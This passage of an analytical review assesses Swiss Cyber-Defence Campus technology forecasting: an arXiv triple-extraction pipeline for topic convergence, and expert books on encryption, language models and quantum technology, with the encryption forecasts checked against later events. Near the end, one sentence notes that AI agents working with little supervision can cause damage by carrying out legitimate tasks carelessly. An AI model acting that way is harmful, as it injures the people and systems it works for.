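Most sentences in a paper contain nothing specific about technology, so the pipeline applies three filters. The first removes terms that are too rare in a reference collection of arXiv papers. The second removes everyday vocabulary by comparing this collection with general books. The third removes words that occur across many fields of science. "Works, demonstrate, superior performance" fails the third filter because "works" is a common term for earlier research in every field.

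The filter for rare terms is awkward for a system meant to find new technologies, because its reference collection consists of all papers from the last quarter of 2023 and a sample from earlier years. The filter would reject a word coined in 2024, but it can accept a word that became common only in 2023, even in a paper from 2018. Analyses of earlier years therefore use some information from later ones.

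Authors also use different names for the same thing. Sternfeld and colleagues group similar terms with a method they call noun stapling, which compares the spelling of words by their three-letter sequences. "Model" has three such sequences, and "models" has the same three and one more. One of these seven sequences has no match, so the similarity of the two words is 1 − 1/7, or 0.86. Another formula combines the similarities of the words into a score for the whole term. "Language model" and "language models" score 0.96, above the threshold of 0.85, so the pipeline groups them.

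The researchers compared terms by spelling because it is fast and because embeddings had again worked badly for specialised terms. But spelling is a poor guide to meaning. By the same formulas, "supervised learning" and "unsupervised learning" score 0.97, although they are opposite approaches, while "chatbot" and "conversational agent" score zero, although they mean nearly the same thing.

The pipeline tracks these groups as topics. To define the topics for language models, it took key terms from the abstracts of papers that mention such models, grouped them and assigned each triple to the topics it matched. Spelling visibly affected the results. For example, the five most frequent terms in "Conversational AI", one of the two largest topics, include "generation" and "generative adversarial", although the second refers to a technique best known for producing images.

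Convergence between two topics is measured by their Jaccard similarity:

J = (triples that belong to both topics) / (triples that belong to at least one)

If 300 triples concern retrieval and 200 concern chatbots, including 100 that concern both, the similarity is 100/400, or 0.25. A rising value suggests that the topics are converging. The value is a ratio, so it does not rise merely because researchers publish more papers.

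### The convergence patterns

Sternfeld and colleagues extracted 20.8 million triples from 278,625 arXiv preprints on AI and related subjects, about 75 per paper. In a separate run, they extracted another 3 million from 9,793 US patent applications that mention language models.

In the preprints, several pairs of topics began to overlap quickly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but some overlapped less again in 2024. The link between conversational agents and retrieval augmentation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, was stronger and still growing. The researchers named both as emerging transformative technologies as of the end of 2024.

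They also mapped which topics were gaining or losing connections. A connection counts as emerging if more than 70% of its triples date from 2022 or later. By this measure, instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests, was converging with natural language, while language understanding and fact checking were diverging. This is weaker evidence than the Jaccard similarities because it uses raw counts, and the number of AI papers was growing fast. Even a connection that grew only as fast as the field would have had a large share of its triples in the later years.

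The patent applications pointed to models that write code and speech recognition that runs on the user's device. They also showed weakening links between image processing and blockchain, which the researchers attributed to the collapse of the market for digital collectibles known as NFTs. Terms related to language models surged in the patents in mid-2024, about a year and a half after they rose on arXiv. Sternfeld and colleagues take this as a sign that preprints allow earlier detection. But the gap is about as long as the usual eighteen-month delay in publishing applications, so it may reflect that delay more than when companies took up the technology.

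These patterns are plausible, but they appeared late. The clearest signals in the preprints follow ChatGPT's release, by which time language models were already widely known. Programmers had also been paying for AI coding assistants since 2022. The results are better evidence that the pipeline can describe a field in detail than that it can give early warning.

### Hindsight and small models

The choice of case further weakens the evidence. Sternfeld and colleagues picked language models because they had already transformed the field, and chose the arXiv categories and years to match that history. A fair test would also include fields where topics converged but no such change followed. Without those cases, nobody can say how often the pipeline would raise a false alarm.

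A benchmark from outside the group tests forecasts against later research. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave language models the literature on a topic up to a cutoff date, asked for up to five research ideas and compared these with papers published afterwards. They repeated this 624 times across 52 topics. Their scoring is imperfect because a broad idea is easier to match with a later paper than a precise one. A similar test could work for the triple pipeline if its reference collection and topics were also frozen at the cutoff.

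The extraction models are easier to improve. The researchers used only small open models so that others could repeat the work on modest hardware, and because commercial services would have been costly for hundreds of thousands of documents. By late 2026 these models are several generations old. *The Empowerment of Science of Science by Large Language Models* (2025) proposed extracting similar triples with DeepSeek-V3, an open model with hundreds of billions of parameters. A stronger model could help most with grouping terms, since it might recognise that "chatbot" and "conversational agent" mean much the same thing. The group's revised paper, available by July 2026, explains the choice of small models more fully and adds examples of triples that the filters keep or remove, but its case studies still end in 2024.

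## The expert studies on encryption, language models and quantum technology

Counts of papers and patents show where researchers and companies put their effort, but not what holds a technology back or whether Switzerland should buy it. The Campus turns to experts for those questions. Its monitoring team has helped edit three open-access books, on encryption (2023), language models (2024) and quantum technology (2025). The encryption book is the best test of expert judgement because its contributors had to look ahead to 2025, which has now passed.

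### Thirty-eight technologies, fifty experts

*Trends in Data Protection and Encryption Technologies* (Mulder, Mermoud et al., 2023) presents a study that the Campus carried out for the NCSC in 2022. The Swiss Confederation had asked the Campus to identify the 38 most relevant technologies in the field, analyse their expected development until 2025 and work out what this meant for the military, civil society and the economy. Fifty experts from universities, government and industry contributed. The electronic edition came out on 31 July 2023, less than two and a half years before the end of the forecast period.

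Five of the book's six parts cover the 38 technologies, and the sixth contains data analyses and the conclusion. Ten chapters cover the foundations of encryption, seven cover narrow applications such as digital signatures, and nine cover broader applications, including blockchain and electronic voting. Three cover ways of protecting data without encrypting it, and the remaining nine describe uses such as secure messaging and 5G. The editors give no selection criteria in their preface or conclusion, so a reader can't tell whether they judged a missing technology unimportant or overlooked it.

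Each chapter is a factsheet of a few pages that defines the technology, describes trends, discusses the consequences for Switzerland and ends with a short conclusion. Many chapters also discuss whether Switzerland should make the technology or buy it. The shared format makes the book easy to consult, but it does not require the section on trends to include a date, a probability or a measure of success, so many of the forecasts are vague.

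The fifty experts assessed different technologies. Of the 38 chapters, 26 have a single author, and employees of one consulting firm, Eraneos, wrote or co-wrote 11. Only eight chapters have a named reviewer. Mulder and colleagues report no scoring or averaging of opinions, and nothing like a Delphi survey, a common forecasting method in which several experts estimate the same thing, see each other's answers and revise their own.

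The book's chapters disagree about when quantum computers will be able to crack common encryption. Jasper Rödiger, of the electronics company Rohde & Schwarz, wrote that they would "soon" be able to do so. In the next chapter, Linus Gasser of EPFL wrote that this still required exponential advances, and that experts differed widely on when it would happen, if at all. This is one of the book's most important questions for an office that has to plan the replacement of its encryption.

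Mulder's conclusion summarises the experts' views too favourably. He wrote that the technologies were ready for use or soon would be, with no signs of being outdated. But the first chapter describes the one-time pad, a cipher whose key is as long as the message, as hardly usable outside special government cases. His summary also puts all 38 technologies in the same class, which does not help a buyer choose between them.

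### The dated expectations

Some authors did commit themselves to a period or a date:

| Technology | Expectation | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric encryption | Recommended algorithms and key sizes stay the same | Next decade |
| Hash functions | No significant development | Next few years |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Impact reaches far past the study's horizon | Well beyond 2025 |
| Homomorphic encryption | Specialised hardware becomes available | By 2025 |
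| Threshold cryptography | American standards and widely available implementations unlikely | Until 2025 |
| Post-quantum cryptography | Complete migration | Only after 2035 |

The first two are forecasts of no change in mature fields. Such forecasts are usually right, so they are weak evidence of skill. Rödiger's chapter, on sending encryption keys with single particles of light, also contains dates, but these are the projects' own targets. China aimed to cover the country with its network by 2025, and the European Union wanted a fully operational one by 2027. Rödiger did not estimate how likely either was to succeed.

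### Post-quantum cryptography

Public-key encryption relies on one-way functions, which are easy to calculate and very hard to reverse. Anyone with a private key can quickly compute the matching public key, but computing the private key from the public one would take today's computers far too long. Gasser (2023), in *Post-quantum Cryptography*, explained that a powerful quantum computer could do this within minutes for RSA and elliptic curves, the two most common methods. Post-quantum cryptography replaces these with methods that run on ordinary computers but use functions that should resist quantum computers too.

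Gasser argued for starting long before a quantum computer exists, because an attacker can copy encrypted data today and decrypt it later. If the switch takes m years, the data must stay secret for s years and a suitable quantum computer is q years away, some secrets will leak whenever

m + s > q

For example, a bank that finishes switching to quantum-resistant encryption in 2035 and must keep its records secret for ten years is safe only if no quantum computer able to break its old encryption exists before 2045.

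He advised banks to begin testing by 2025 at the latest and to consider finishing most of the work by 2035. This advice can't be proved wrong in the way a forecast can. He also expected the migration to be complete only after 2035, which can't be confirmed for years.

In July 2022 the American standards institute NIST selected four algorithms, three for signatures and only one for encryption. Gasser warned that there would be no alternative if the encryption algorithm failed. NIST shared this concern and continued to examine other candidates. It finalised its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, and in March 2025 it chose a second encryption algorithm, HQC, as a backup based on different mathematics. National agencies have since issued timetables and purchasing guidelines for the switch to post-quantum cryptography, according to the Wikipedia article *Post-quantum cryptography*.

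Gasser also saw a "high probability" that some of the proposed algorithms would be vulnerable to attack, and recommended hybrid encryption, which combines an old method with a new one so that the data stay safe if either fails. The advice was sound, since researchers had already found attacks on two entries in NIST's competition. His forecast is almost impossible to refute, because he named neither the algorithms nor a date.

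### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with data it cannot read. In a simplified example, three employees each add the same secret number, 1,000, to their salary before sending it to a server. The server adds up the three numbers, and the employees subtract 3,000 from the result to get the true total. Real schemes are far more secure, and Craig Gentry proved in 2009 that homomorphic encryption can support any computation. A hospital could use it to have a cloud company analyse patient records without revealing them to the company.

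The main obstacle is speed. Jean-Pierre Hubaux of EPFL, who wrote the chapter in Mulder and colleagues, expected specialised chips to become available by 2025 and to bring improvements of "several orders of magnitude", or at least a hundredfold. Few other forecasts in the book include both a date and a magnitude.

The available evidence suggests that Hubaux was too optimistic about the date. In mid-2024, the OECD's *Key concepts and current technical trends in cryptography for policy makers* still classed homomorphic encryption as promising research rather than a fully developed technology. IAPP's *The latest in homomorphic encryption*, an undated article from an association of privacy professionals, described the new hardware as still under development, including chips sponsored by the American defence research agency DARPA. Neither source shows what customers could buy at the end of 2025.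 Hubaux also did not specify whether "available" meant a working prototype or a product, which could decide whether his forecast counts as correct.

His broader expectation, that the technology would soon become more relevant, has proved more accurate. Apple, for instance, introduced it on the iPhone in 2024 so that a phone can look up an unknown caller on a server without revealing the number to the server.

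### Threshold cryptography

Threshold cryptography divides a private key among several parties so that no single one can use or leak it. In the simplest case, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each party receives one other point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point reveals nothing about the key because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. More complicated curves require more points. In practice, the parties sign or decrypt jointly without putting the key together.

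If up to F parties may be dishonest, F + 1 must cooperate, and the system needs more than 2F parties in total. With five parties, for example, any three can sign a document, and two dishonest parties can neither forge nor block a signature.

Christian Cachin of the University of Bern thought it unlikely that NIST's work on the subject would produce standards and widely available implementations before 2025. He pointed out that NIST would have to settle data formats, how the parties exchange messages, and the security parameters, and that its effort had not yet gained much momentum. He was right about the standards, as NIST was still revising its call for proposals in March 2025.

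A research group linked to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which Cachin had also mentioned, moved faster, publishing a specification for a threshold signature scheme called FROST in June 2024. The specification is not a formal internet standard.

This is probably the best of the three forecasts. Cachin predicted delay, which is often a safe prediction for standards, but gave specific reasons. Paper counts would have been a poor guide because the research dates back to about 1990 and the remaining difficulties were in agreeing on details.

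### Counts as a check on the experts

Two chapters in the sixth part use data in place of opinion. In the first, Glavackij, Ismail and Percia David counted papers in OpenAlex and views of Wikipedia pages. They measured growth in papers as

growth ratio = (average monthly papers, January–March 2022) / (average monthly papers, January–March 2012)

A ratio above 2 counted as strong growth, one from 1.05 to 2 as moderate and anything lower as none. The same limits applied to page views, over six years. Interest in blockchain was high and grew strongly in both sources. Post-quantum cryptography had a small but fast-growing following.

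The measure is crude. Doubling in ten years requires only 7% growth a year, and part of that may come from the growth of science and of the database. The ratio also compares only the start and end of the period, so a technology that peaked in 2018 and then declined could still count as growing strongly.

Mulder concluded that these figures supported the experts with only minor differences, but at least one difference, over functional encryption, was larger. This technique gives a server the answer to one specific question about encrypted data, such as whether an e-mail is spam, and nothing else. Romain Gay of IBM expected it to become increasingly valuable and listed developments likely to speed up its use. Glavackij, Ismail and Percia David found little interest and no growth, and called it a niche technology. Both assessments may be right, since a niche technology can become important later,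 but a decision-maker would want to know why they differ.

In the second data chapter, Lucía Gómez Teijeiro and Thomas Maillart of the University of Geneva studied open-source software on GitHub. They searched for 41 technologies related to those in the book and collected data on the matching repositories, which are folders holding a project's code and documentation. They recorded when each one was created and grouped them by the words in their descriptions. Blockchain and digital signatures formed recognisable groups, while other technologies were spread across several groups.

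They found that the number of new repositories was growing exponentially at a rate of 0.88, but gave no unit for this rate. If it is per year, the number grew 2.4-fold annually and nearly 60% of all the repositories would date from the last year, growth that seems too fast for data going back to 2008. The total number of repositories is also unclear, as it is 3,456 in the introduction and 9,003 in a footnote.

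Gómez Teijeiro and Maillart then combined three models to forecast, for each technology, how the pace of new projects would change until the end of 2024. They reported no test on earlier years and presented the forecasts only as a chart. Anyone could still check the forecasts by counting the repositories again, which is an advantage over most of the expert chapters. But the number of repositories is a poor measure of how much a technology is used. OpenSSL, which protects much of the web, counts as a single project, and a thousand copies of an old encryption program would look like growth. Gómez Teijeiro and Maillart noted that new repositories take less effort to create as more code accumulates, because programmers can copy what exists.

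### The books on language models and quantum technology

Kucharavy, Plancherel and colleagues, again including Mulder, Mermoud and Lenders, edited *Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (2024). It follows a single technology from how it works to the threats it creates and the possible defences, whereas the encryption book treats many technologies briefly and separately. The aim was to anticipate how attackers might use language models. One part of the book is an attempt to forecast how exposed organisations would become and how the underlying science would develop.

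This approach suits a fast-changing subject better than 38 separate factsheets, because a forecast about attacks depends on forecasts about the models and their adoption. It is also harder to score, since a warning that leads people to protect themselves may prevent the event it describes.

The book divides the threats into two groups: criminals who use language models as tools, and weaknesses that models introduce into the software around them. Both remain problems, but they no longer cover the whole risk. By late 2026, models often worked as agents on long tasks with little supervision, and an agent can do damage by carrying out a legitimate task carelessly, with no criminal involved.

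The Cyber-Defence Campus released the third book, *Quantum Technologies* (Jang-Jaccard, Caroff and colleagues, 2026), in December 2025. More than 40 experts from around the world contributed, according to the Campus, whereas the encryption book's authors nearly all worked in Switzerland. The book covers the main types of quantum technology and the obstacles to each, the threat to current encryption and possible remedies, national strategies, and tools for monitoring trends. It returns to the question on which Rödiger and Gasser differed, drawing on more specialists and covering it at far greater length. It is too early to judge its longer-term expectations.

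Mulder described the encryption book as a snapshot of 2022 and called for a re-evaluation in 2025, partly to check how accurate its predictions were. The two later books covered other subjects. However, the Cyber-Defence Campus also publishes twice-yearly reports on quantum technology. The August 2025 edition opens with an analysis of trends, including the development of "quantum volume", a measure of the largest calculation a quantum computer can perform reliably.

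Regular reports, unlike a single book, let readers compare an expectation with the next set of figures. An expert still has to interpret those figures. A machine's quantum volume, for example, is 2^n if it can reliably run a test calculation with n quantum bits and n steps. Raising n from 20 to 25 therefore multiplies the quantum volume by 32, but the machine is still far too small to break the encryption that banks use.
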